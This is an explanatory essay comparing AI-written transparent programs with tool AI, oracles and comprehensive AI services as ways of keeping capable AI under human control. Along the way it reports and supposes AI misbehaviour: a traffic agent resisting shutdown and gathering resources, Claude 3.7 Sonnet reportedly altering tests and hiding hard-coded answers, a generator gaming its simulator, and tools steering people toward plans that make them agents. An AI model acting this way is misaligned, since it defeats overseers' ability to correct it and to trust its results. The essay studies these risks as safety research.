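# Deploying transparent programs written by AI, compared with tool AI, oracles and comprehensive AI services

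## Why some proposals avoid building AI agents

Deploying transparent programs written by AI is a proposal for getting useful work out of very capable AI systems while giving them little direct control over anything. A capable model, whose inner workings nobody can read, writes an ordinary program that people can read. People check the program and then use it without the model. Tool AI, oracles and comprehensive AI services are older proposals of the same kind in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. All four rest on the belief that much of the value people expect from AI does not require an agent, which is an AI that pursues goals in the world by itself.

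### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over time to bring about some outcome. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky reduced this to two steps, calculating which action would maximize a chosen quantity given the available data and then executing that action. Plenty of existing software is an agent in this minimal sense, including IBM's Watson when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and spoke its own answers.

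Watson caused little worry because the concern in AI safety is about an agent that is far more capable and also has a persistent goal, meaning an objective it keeps pursuing across separate tasks, questions or sessions. A chess program's objective ends with each game, and the next game starts from nothing, but an instruction to keep a company profitable has no end point.

A city might give a very capable AI agent the job of timing the traffic signals at 200 junctions, with a standing instruction to keep the average wait as low as possible. Waits go up while the agent is off, so it would rate plans in which engineers switch it off next spring as worse, and plans that make this less likely as better. More cameras and computing power would improve its forecasts of the queues, and authority over bus routes and roadworks would probably help more than either. The city didn't ask for any of these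 instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any objective, such as resources or staying switched on. The agent would have much the same ones if the city had asked for cleaner air or faster ambulances.

An AI agent that manages traffic could resist being switched off without any fear or ambition, simply because it can calculate far enough ahead to see that staying on would improve its score. The signal controllers that many cities already run also adjust to traffic, but they pose no such threat because they can only calculate how long a green light should last. The risk also depends on how long the objective lasts. If the agent's instruction covered only this morning's rush hour, still being on next spring would add nothing to its score. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) links instrumental goals, such as staying on, to final goals that have no limit in scope or time.

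Karnofsky was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity, for the charity evaluator GiveWell. By his summary, the institute expected an AI far more intelligent than people to have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to reshape the world toward the highest score with people unable to stop it. The institute wanted to get the function right before anyone switched on such a system. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could. He imagined the institute completing a formal argument for its design, having 100 of the best-qualified people alive check it, and launching the system. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Someone with a similar view might naturally ask whether the work needs an agent at all.

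### Four proposals

Karnofsky's own alternative was tool AI, which works out options and displays them for people to choose and act on. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already argued about it in a phone call that May and in the emails that followed. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, feared a machine that would improve itself beyond anyone's control. Karnofsky asked why a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could not report them instead of acting on them. He sketched a short program that turns the user's request into a scoring rule, goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data, scores it, and keeps the best one. The last line reports that action instead of carrying it out. He thought only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. His example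 was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. The 2012 essay generalized this by describing an agent and a tool that both calculate the best action, after which the agent's instruction is "execute" and the tool's is "summarize the calculation for the user".

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. *Thinking inside the box*, a peer-reviewed article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) in the journal *Minds and Machines*, examines in detail how to control an oracle that may be much more intelligent than people and may have flawed goals. In a scheme that Tallinn passed on to Karnofsky in 2011, Bostrom also distinguished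 oracles from genies, which fulfil wishes, and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The city's traffic agent is a small-scale sovereign because it acts on a standing instruction.

Tools and oracles are easy to confuse because both produce information that people act on. In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky himself described his idea as a form of oracle, but by 2012 he wanted to keep the two apart. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an AI with a goal of its own. Its builders either kept it in a box because the goal was dangerous or designed the goal so carefully that the AI aimed to give helpful answers. A tool, as he conceived it, calculates without any goal.

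Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published Drexler's proposal, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), as a report in 2019, after he had shared it in pieces online for about two years. He models general AI as many services, each with its own bounded task, such as translating text, recognising speech or designing aircraft parts. The collection as a whole is general because it includes the service of building new services. Some systems interpret what a client asks for, others suggest how to implement it, and others test the result, monitor it in use and upgrade it. No single system has to be good at everything or rewrite itself, which Drexler summarises as "stable systems build stable systems". CAIS can include agents as one class of product among others, and a service may act on the world directly, as the software in a self-driving car does. Drexler thought that AI development was already heading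 this way, and he recommended that developers stick to it.

Deploying a written program is the newest of the four ideas. Joar Skalse's *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (2023) compares a mathematical proof with a chess move. A reader can check a proof and trust it without trusting the mathematician, but to trust a chess move, one must either trust the player or be good at chess. Much of the work that people want from advanced AI resembles the chess move. Skalse lists the usual places to look for confidence, which are the answer itself, the network that produced it and the process that trained the network. He adds the option of having the network write a program that people can read and letting that program choose the move. If the program is trustworthy, nobody has to judge the move or trust the network.

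His more practical example is medical advice. Developers can train and test a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, until it probably never recommends homeopathy, but they cannot try every input. With an expert system, a program that applies explicit written rules, they might be able to establish that no input leads to that recommendation. In this scheme, the capable, opaque model is the generator. It produces the transparent artifact, which is a program, rule set or simple model that people can read and that runs without the generator. Skalse says it is an empirical question whether a generator can write such a program for every job it could do itself.

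### The same job under each proposal

In the city example, the engineers have to time the signals at 200 junctions. Under tool AI, the city would install a planner in its traffic office that works out timing plans and displays the best few with the queues to expect, and the engineers would enter the plan they chose. With an oracle, the engineers would ask a closed-off system a question, such as which timings give the shortest average wait on a weekday morning, and the system would output only the answer. Under CAIS, one service would run the signals and do nothing else, while separate services would forecast traffic, monitor the results and build the next version. On Skalse's plan, the city would install a program of readable timing rules that the generator wrote and the engineers checked, and the generator would have no connection to the lights.

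*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the economics of tool and agent AIs, also uses traffic as an illustration. Its example of a tool is a route planner that answers drivers' questions better than any person could, but doesn't drive the car or control a country's traffic lights. Such a tool wouldn't solve the city's problem, because someone or something has to control the lights. The proposals differ on who or what does this, and on how much the capable AI is involved.

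Distinguishing design time from run time helps to keep the accounts apart. Design time is when people and AI systems write and check an artifact, and run time is when the artifact is in use. For the readable program, design time might last a month, and run time begins when the signals start to follow it. Software developers routinely make this distinction, and Drexler relies on it heavily. A developer can use far more data and computation to build a service than the service uses on any one job, and can test the finished version before releasing it. The methods that produced that version may involve a great deal of learning, but the version itself can be a fixed object that learns nothing further. Tools and oracles have a design time too, but the capable system is also the thing in use, and it runs again whenever an engineer wants a new plan.

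Deployed autonomy is how much a system in use decides and does without a person approving each step. It comes in degrees and depends on what counts as a step. If every signal has a 90-second cycle, the 200 junctions complete 8,000 cycles an hour, too many for a traffic office to approve one at a time. With a tool or an oracle, the engineers approve a plan, perhaps one for each part of the day, and ordinary controllers carry it out. The written program and the CAIS service can change the timings from one cycle to the next without anyone's approval, so their deployed autonomy is much higher.

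A system can have high autonomy once deployed without having a persistent goal. For example, timing rules for traffic signals can respond to every queue in a city even if they contain nothing about the future. Conversely, an oracle of the kind Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss might have a goal that lasts for years, even though it affects the world only by printing answers.

| Proposal | Who acts | What persists between tasks | Where the capable system sits | What people check |
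|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | People, after looking at the options | The software and its data; by design, no goal | In the office, at run time | Each suggested plan |
| Oracle | People, after reading the answer | Possibly a goal, depending on how the oracle works inside | Behind a narrow channel, at run time | Each answer, and the channel |
| Comprehensive AI services | The service, within its task | The released version; no goal beyond the task | In the development services, and in the deployed service if the task calls for it | The service, through tests before release and monitoring afterwards |
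| Written program | The program | The program's text and any data that it stores | With the developers, at design time | The program itself, before use |

The oracle's entry under persistence is the vaguest in the table because the definition of an oracle restricts only the system's outputs. It doesn't specify what, if anything, happens inside the system between questions.

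## How a capable model writes a program that people can read

Since nobody approves a written program's choices one by one, its text has to be right, or at least safe, before anyone installs it.

Google has put such a program to work in its data centres, where a scheduler called Borg assigns incoming computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are mostly idle, and the leftover capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score the results, wrote a new rule for choosing the machine. The whole rule appears in the company's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*. If c is the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use up, and m is the share of its free memory, then the machine's score is

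−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores.

Anyone who remembers school algebra can work out what this function does. A job that would take a quarter of the free processing capacity and a quarter of the free memory scores −2.5. If it would take a quarter of the processing capacity and three quarters of the memory, the score falls to about −4.3, because the last two terms grow as c and m become more unequal. The rule steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave the other idle, and the first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. A reader can also see that the function would divide by zero if a job needed no processing capacity, so the surrounding software has to rule that out.

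### From specification to use

Developers start by specifying the program, usually with a description of the task, some starter code and an evaluator, which is software that runs and scores candidate programs. For the Borg rule, the starter code was the rule Google already used, and the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past jobs on past states of the machines. A city would need a simulator of its own streets and a scoring formula. If the formula counted only drivers' waits, a program that never let pedestrians cross would score very well. Developers often notice such gaps only after they see what the search produces. The experts who used AlphaEvolve in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months uncovering constraints that weren't apparent at the start.

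Next, the generator drafts candidates. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) used a fairly typical procedure to write controllers for simulated robots. Each prompt contained the task and two of the best programs so far, and the language model wrote a new program by combining the two, changing one or starting from scratch. Language models are poor at picking exact numbers, such as how hard to push a joint for a given error, so Bosio and colleagues replaced every number in a draft with a placeholder and used a conventional optimizer to find good values by trial and error. With the same small model writing the drafts, the optimizer raised the reward for a simulated four-legged robot from 33.8 to 152.5, and for a simple pendulum from 533 to 591. People can follow the structure of the finished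 controller, but its numbers were chosen only because they scored well.

Testing continues throughout the drafting. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics problems, using ordinary code to run each candidate and give it a numerical score, with no element of chance or opinion. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project to speed up computing on encrypted data, only correct programs with top scores return to the pool that supplies the model's next examples. A search that runs thousands of candidates against one test tends to find programs that happen to suit that test, so Google's engineers also measured the new Borg rule on recent workloads that the search had never used.

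Then people read the result and send back corrections. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. It wrote the proposal in Verilog, the language chip designers use, and the designers confirmed that the circuit would still be correct. It also rewrote low-level code for running a large AI model. Automatic tests compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which tests alone could not have shown. In the simplest revision loop, a description of any fault the readers find goes into the next prompt, and the generator tries again.

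After that, the developers freeze one version and install it, and the generator plays no further part. Google rolled the Borg rule out to its entire fleet. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, the rule had by then been in production for over a year and recovered on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The developers considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, but chose code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict. The performance results are Google's own measurements of its own product. The task was also forgiving, since the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found can run a job, and a bad ranking would waste capacity without breaking anything.

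### Trusting the program without trusting its author

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* makes the theoretical case for this procedure. Skalse relates his contrast between proofs and chess moves to a distinction in the theory of computation. Problems in the class NP, such as sudoku, have answers that are easy to check even if they are hard to find. Problems in harder classes may have no quick check, so someone who doubts a chess move may have to redo most of the analysis.

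People can check a program without judging each of its decisions. A traffic engineer may not know whether 34 seconds of green was the best choice at a certain junction at 8:15, but can still read the rule that produced it. One careful reading also covers every decision the program will make, whereas checking decisions individually takes the same effort each time.

The medical-advice example shows how such a check might go. Suppose the expert system contains 5,000 rules, each ending in a recommendation, and can output nothing else. A checker can search those recommendations for homeopathy, and if it isn't there, no patient's description can lead to it. A chatbot has no such list to search because it composes its advice word by word. The check doesn't show whether the other recommendations are any good, and someone has to think of homeopathy before they can look for it. Skalse was fairly sure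 in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could write a decent medical expert system with a little direction, but he reported no attempt. He also conceded that in practice people would have to get the generator to write code without backdoors that they couldn't detect.

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do every job, such as that of a chief executive, but he argues that one could do any job done by a network that can be strongly interpreted. Strong interpretability, which many researchers hope for, means explaining everything a trained network does in terms that people understand. A full explanation of how a network runs a company would amount to a set of instructions for running a company, which someone could write out as a program. So if no readable program could do the job, strong interpretability must fail for any network that does it.

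The argument works well against interpretability researchers who say that readable programs for hard jobs are impossible. But it shows only that such a program exists, and Skalse accepts that finding it might be infeasible even with the help of powerful AI. The argument also doesn't apply to more modest interpretability work. Researchers might learn to detect when a network is about to deceive someone without ever being able to write down everything else it does.

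A commenter under the post made a related argument that producing some program that performs about as well as a given network, along with an explanation of that program, can't be harder than explaining the network. Anyone who has explained the network has already done both, because the network itself can serve as the program. Writing a new program may be much easier, because the writer is free to choose a tidier design.

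### Constructability

Segerie and Gédéon turned a similar idea into a development plan in 2024 and called it constructability. In ordinary training, every error changes weights slightly throughout the network, and nobody can say what any one change was for. In their scheme, a language model proposes each addition or correction to an AI written in plain code as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. Reviewers who later find bad behaviour can trace it to the change that introduced it and see why someone accepted that change.

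The generator would code as well as a very good human programmer, though not the best, and could work on a huge scale. Because nobody could guarantee that it was safe, the developers would keep it in the laboratory. They would put its code through automatic reviews, human audits and tests as thorough as those for SQLite, a widely used database program that has 590 lines of tests for each line of code. They would run robots in simulation first. Segerie and Gédéon compare the result to Voyager, a system in which a language model plays Minecraft by writing new functions as it goes. In their version, people would examine every function and delete dangerous ones, such as "combat humans", before deploying the program, and would not let it learn afterwards.

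Their main evidence that this could work is Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Between version 1.0 and version 10, its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. So a program can become superhuman without becoming too long to read. But chess suits such programs unusually well, because its rules are exact and a computer can look many moves ahead.

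For messier jobs, Segerie and Gédéon rely on the amount of labour that AI could supply. They cite a forecast that the developer of a model in 2030 could run enough copies of it to do 1.8 million years of human work. They put the effort behind IBM's Watson at about 100 person-years and the effort behind Google's entire codebase at about 0.6 million. They also estimate that a person who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know 10 million concepts. At ten lines each, these would take 100 million lines of code, about as much as macOS. That is a feasible amount to write, but someone who read one line per second for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 14 years to read it, so Segerie and Gédéon expect to need AI help with the audit as well.

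Labour won't help if some abilities don't break down into parts that people can name. Segerie and Gédéon call this the central crux and ran a small experiment on it. The task was to recognise one class of photographs, mostly daisies, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Plain code seemed too hard, so they trained separate small networks, each with fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers, to spot petals, flower centres, leaves and stems, and then combined their outputs. The combination was right 76 percent of the time on a test set where guessing would get 50 percent. A single conventional network of comparable size got 92 percent.

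The prototype had some of the advantages they had hoped for. When the centre detector failed on an image, they could see which part was at fault. They could also replace the petal detector with one trained on somewhat different data without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But the language models they tried were too unreliable at sorting the training images, so they did this by hand. They consider their case for feasibility very reasonable and their case for safety a bit weaker, partly because the safety case assumes that no laboratory will use its own confined coder directly.

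### Written programs against trained networks

Several groups have since had language models write controllers and compared these programs with neural networks on the same task. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. At each step the controller receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote and revised a pool of ten programs over 50 generations. They compared the programs with a neural network of about 10,000 adjustable numbers, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on about the same number of simulated steps.

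The best program had 59 lines and landed in 70 percent of runs, against 60 percent for the network. It brakes if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 when high up, 0.5 in the middle and 0.2 near the ground, and an engineer who thought 0.2 was too high could change it in a few seconds. The program's average reward was lower than the network's, 144 against 214, because it tended either to land well or to fail completely. Guo and colleagues argue that the landing rate matters more for jobs such as delivering a package, where the outcome is all or nothing.

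The ten-point gap is weak evidence that the program lands more reliably than the network. Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten landing attempts, and if the success rates come from the same ten, the program made one more landing than the network. The 70 percent is also the result for the best program from a longer search. In shorter searches, the best of three methods, which gave the model a description of how earlier programs had crashed, averaged 40 percent over five runs. The other two, which gave it little more than code and scores, averaged 22 and 16 percent.

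Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also used Lunar Lander and added Car Racing, where the controller steers from camera images. They used GPT-4o-mini to write the programs and gave it pictures of each program's runs as well as its scores. They developed every controller on a few practice courses and then tested it on ten others. On Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means landing every time, and on Car Racing, 100 is a perfect score.

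| Controller | Lunar Lander, practice | Lunar Lander, unseen | Car Racing, practice | Car Racing, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Network trained with DQN, an older method | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| Network trained with PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Written program, scores only | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Written program, scores and pictures | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

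The best of the written programs performed about as well as PPO. Every controller that had improved through practice did worse on unseen courses, while the untouched starting program did about the same on practice and unseen courses. Code can therefore overfit its tests as a network can, and a good practice score doesn't replace reading the code. The evidence on readability is thin. Twenty graduate students in computing reported that they could understand the code, but Hu and colleagues don't report asking them to predict what it would do or to find a planted fault. When the search had no starting program, a better generator helped. GPT-5-mini reached 1.013 on the Lunar Lander practice courses, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4o-mini.

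The most ambitious comparison is in a blog post, Weng (2026), *Learning Beyond Gradients*. Jiayi Weng maintains software for running game simulations and wanted players that take little compute to test it with. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write them without training any neural network. Codex wrote a program, ran it, looked at logs and videos of the failures, and edited the code. It then simplified the code and checked that the score hadn't dropped.

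In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the program got stuck at 387 points because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex found the loop in the video and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim if the program hasn't scored for a while. After two more fixes, the program reached 864, the maximum. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Codex began with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,300. It then added a planner that tries dozens of small variations on the next few movements in a physics simulator and makes the first movement of the best variation. The average score rose to about 6,000, within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, though few real robots could use such an accurate simulator. The Ant program is an agent in Karnofsky's minimal sense, because it calculates the best action and executes it. Its code is readable,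 so anyone can see that it plans only a few steps ahead.

Weng then ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games without human help, three times for each game with each of two kinds of input, for 342 searches in total. He scaled the scores so that 1 means human level. After about a million steps of play, the median was 0.32 for programs that worked from the screen image, well above PPO at that stage. By 9.7 million steps it was 0.81, while two versions of PPO had reached 0.88 and 0.92 by 10 million. Taking the best single run for each game gives 1.18, but this selects runs after their scores are known. The comparison also leaves out the cost of running Codex. Codex wrote the experiment reports itself.

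The medians don't show how much the results varied between games. PPO was much stronger on several, including Atlantis and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of correct moves, one run scored 400 points, but its program was essentially a recording of 86 moves played back in order, with no way to recover if anything changed. Weng presents this as a failure of ordinary rules that react to the current state. He also doubts that pure code could cope with complex perception, and says he can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet without a neural network. The daisy experiment, with its small networks and 76 percent result, supports his doubt.

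### Whether intelligence is too messy to write down

A commenter on Skalse's post gave a reason to expect these limits. The commenter argued that every example of intelligent behaviour comes from a large mass of optimized computation, either a brain or a trained network, and none comes from an expert system. The details of intelligence might be too many and too irregular for anyone to understand. Skalse replied that this is probably true to some extent, that nobody knows how far, and that if it's completely true, strong interpretability fails as well. His reply is fair as a comparison between two research programmes, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs a system it can trust for a job that no readable program can do.

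The same commenter pointed out that writing a readable general intelligence would itself take a general intelligence. Skalse agreed, and said that the purpose is to use an AI whose inner workings people can't interpret to produce systems they can trust, not to avoid building a general intelligence.

Another commenter objection was a guess that a small network, trained from scratch on examples produced by GPT-4, would beat hand-made rules on any interesting task, such as judging the sentiment of a text or paraphrasing. Such tasks are full of edge cases, and many ad hoc rules interact in unexpected ways. Skalse had no counterexample, but he answered that the old rule-based systems failed mainly because they took so much labour, and that a fleet of AI programmers might put 1,000 subjective years into one over a weekend. He added that some loss of performance would be acceptable in exchange for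 transparency.

Weng's work supports the point about labour. He too blames maintenance costs for the decline of hand-written rules, and Codex kept adding rules to its Breakout player without breaking the old ones. He also warns that a program that only grows becomes a "big ball of mud", and that 80 lines in which everything affects everything else can be harder to maintain than 500 well-separated ones. But landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout involve a few clear quantities to track. None of these experiments tested sentiment or paraphrase, so they don't refute the commenter's guess about language.

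A third commenter suggested, as a compromise, that a chess program could combine a readable search through possible moves with a small network that evaluates positions. Strong chess play seems to involve valuing odd features of a position simply because they correlate with winning, so a fully explained player may be out of reach. Skalse agreed that some opaque components would probably be necessary in practice. He didn't mind rules whose only justification is that they work on average, provided that people can understand the rule itself, as with the advice to solve a maze from the end.

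### Programs that call a model while they run

Mixed programs can rely on neural networks much more heavily than a chess player with a small network inside it. In *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) built decision trees in which every branching point is an instruction in plain English. To classify a picture, the program sends it to a language model with the first instruction, follows the branch that matches the reply, and continues until it reaches a label. A language model also writes the instructions, by summarising patterns in labelled examples.

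Wang and colleagues tested these trees on creatures from Palworld, a video game released after the models' training data ended. The best version averaged 95.7 percent accuracy, compared with 84.3 percent for an earlier kind of readable tree. People who classified the pictures by following the written rules scored 90.4 percent. This is better evidence of readability than the students' reports on Car Racing, because the readers had to apply the rules.

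A tree like this still isn't a transparent artifact in the sense used here, because it can't run without a model. Its text is readable but doesn't determine what happens on a given input. Suppose the hospital's expert system had a rule beginning "if the patient describes an emergency", with a language model deciding whether the description fits. Checkers could still confirm that no branch ends in homeopathy, as long as the endings are fixed text. They couldn't confirm that every patient with a heart attack reaches the right branch, because the model might misjudge a strangely worded message.

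The model that runs the tree needn't be the one that wrote it. In the best Palworld result, GPT-4V wrote the rules and Gemini-Vision applied them. A hospital could therefore keep the most capable model out of daily use, but it would still depend on an opaque model to apply the rules. If the supplier replaced that model with a new version, the program's behaviour could change without anyone editing its text.

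## Separating calculation from action: tool AI

Like the decision trees that call a language model, tool AI keeps an opaque model in daily use. It relies on people to decide whether and how to act on the model's output.

### Two programs that differ in one step

In Karnofsky's scheme, the agent and the tool both begin with the instruction "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D". The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarizes the calculation for the user, describing A, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that would give high values of P. In the city's traffic office, P might be the negative of the average wait, D the past year's traffic counts, and A a timing plan for the 200 junctions.

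Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, does not score its results by whether the driver follows them, so nothing in its design favors misleading maps. It might misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, and he thought it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. He also thought developers could set up nearly any existing program as a tool. Watson, for example, could list its top answers with a score for each, without speaking any of them.

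This requires programmers to be able to separate calculation from action in the code. Karnofsky believed they could in most or all modern software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general works by listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers can leave out the instruction to act.

Some people had objected to Karnofsky that very capable AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that developers could stop the process after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of ability, and have a new tool at the end. Others objected that a tool needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. He answered that the data set D is fixed, and that if more data would help, the tool can display a proposal for collecting it and explain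 why. He added that people could later let the tool skip particular steps of review, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

### Explaining a plan to the person who must approve it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012. He pointed out that nobody had described how four parts of the short program Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn would work: understanding what the user wanted, predicting the consequences of actions, searching for good plans, and explaining the chosen plan. Each sounds simple in English, but Yudkowsky thought most of the danger lay in turning the English into mathematics. He concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent.

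Yudkowsky noted that even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. Route planners use shortcuts to find a good route quickly. A planner for open-ended problems would rely on shortcuts far more, so the plan it displayed would depend on those shortcuts as well as on P. He used Rubik's Cube to show how much a strong search might involve. Mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to produce a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They worked out the structure of the puzzle and wrote a program that searches it in a way no unaided person could. He warned that a tool meant to beat human planners would have to do original research and write its own code. The cube also illustrates the appeal of a written program, because nobody has to repeat the research to solve the next cube.

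Explaining recommendations was harder still. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted. Giving plans extra points for being understandable could go wrong, as Yudkowsky showed with an example borrowed from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will certainly die soon, and in despair he kills himself. The disease is gone at no cost, and the answer was accurate and easy to understand. Scoring only the outcome doesn't help either, because a false explanation that leads the user to the right action would score higher than a true one that doesn't.

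A commenter under *Tools versus agents*, another 2012 response to Karnofsky, traced the disagreement more precisely to whether P accounts for the effect of showing someone the plan. If P scores a timing plan by what would happen once the city adopted it, and separate ordinary code prints the winner as a table of green times, the table won't be designed to persuade the engineers. Google Maps draws its routes in roughly this way. But if P includes the readers' reactions, choosing what to display is itself an action, and the tool will choose displays for their effect on people. The separation is easy to keep for a table of green times, but for a plan with 10,000 steps, something has to choose which steps to mention, and fixed code may not be able to do that well.

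Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments, where Karnofsky said that ordinary software developers had repeatedly built understandable displays for programs that don't think as people do. Yudkowsky brought up the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, so it was hard to give anyone a simple reason for a prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders did have good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, but he hadn't looked into it.

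He later became less confident in the tool approach. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, recalled that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unworried. He gave up that idea as he got to know them. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, adds two technical reasons for his change of mind. With reinforcement learning, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning and reinforcement learning also seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still didn't think the tool approach was hopeless.

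The second reason counts less against written programs, because the AI that writes them doesn't need to be transparent. Its behaviour still matters, though. A more recent piece, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't make a model docile just by wanting it to be, because they grow models through training and don't design their behaviour directly. One of its examples is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the exact values the tests expected, or by altering the tests. Some users reported that it also hid these hard-coded answers in other files.

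A generator with this habit might write a traffic-signal program that recognises the simulator's test mornings, plays back timings that suit them, and so gets an excellent score. An engineer reading the program would find a list of traffic counts and ask what it was for, but only if they read every file.

### Plans that give the tool more power

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, imagined asking a superintelligent AI to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, while a tool would show people both and let them choose. But a real plan would be a long series of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician. People would have to choose from summaries, so their safety would depend on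 the rule for what counts as a good summary. If the rule were that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, a plan that rewired their minds until they agreed would satisfy it. Armstrong thought spot-checks were the best available safeguard, but a weak one.

He also noticed a problem with plans that people can interrupt. If a plan's first steps are to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, an agent could simply start on it. People following a tool's advice would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and the tool wouldn't rank it highly. The plans it does rank highly are the ones that people won't want to stop until it's too late. Separating the display from the score doesn't remove this problem, because a realistic prediction of what a plan will achieve has to account for whether people will complete it.

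His later post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, and the tool is itself a resource that may be far more capable than any of the others. The smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. This could happen without being stated in the plan, which might copy the software into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to keep consulting the tool and always follow its advice.

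The traffic engineers might ask their planner how to cut waiting times over the next year, considering every option open to the city. The planner could easily rank connecting itself directly to the signals first, since it could then adjust the timings all day, while the engineers can load only a few plans. It could give this advice without having a goal of its own or deceiving anyone, and the advice might even be correct, at least for waiting times.

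Some commenters were unconvinced. One remarked that Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool with a finite task will finish it and stop. A reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be one that makes it an agent. Another reply conceded that the conclusion certainly held in a toy example, and that working out how far it applied to real systems would take much longer.

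I think how strong the argument is depends mostly on the list of actions the tool can consider. Google Maps chooses among roads, and no road gives Google Maps more power. A planner that can propose anything the city could do can propose a larger role for itself in many ways. Developers can shorten the list, but that makes a general adviser much less useful.

Every few seconds, a written signal program chooses between two outputs at each junction, holding the current green or moving on to the next one. No series of these outputs amounts to a recommendation, so the program can't persuade anyone to give it more power. It doesn't search through plans for the city, and it has no description of the engineers. One of the commenters argued that tools reliably stay tools if their programs are simple and finite enough and don't write code for themselves, and gave examples such as hammers, digital watches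 and compilers.

While it is writing the program, the generator is a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It works out a program that should score well, displays it, and leaves people to install it. Armstrong's argument therefore applies at design time. The best-scoring signal program might be one that reports any unusual queue to the generator and waits for instructions, which would put the capable model back in control of the signals. The engineers can find this out because they read the program that will run, rather than a summary of it, and a call to an outside model would appear as a line in the text. The city can also forbid network connections in the specification and use ordinary software to search the program for them.

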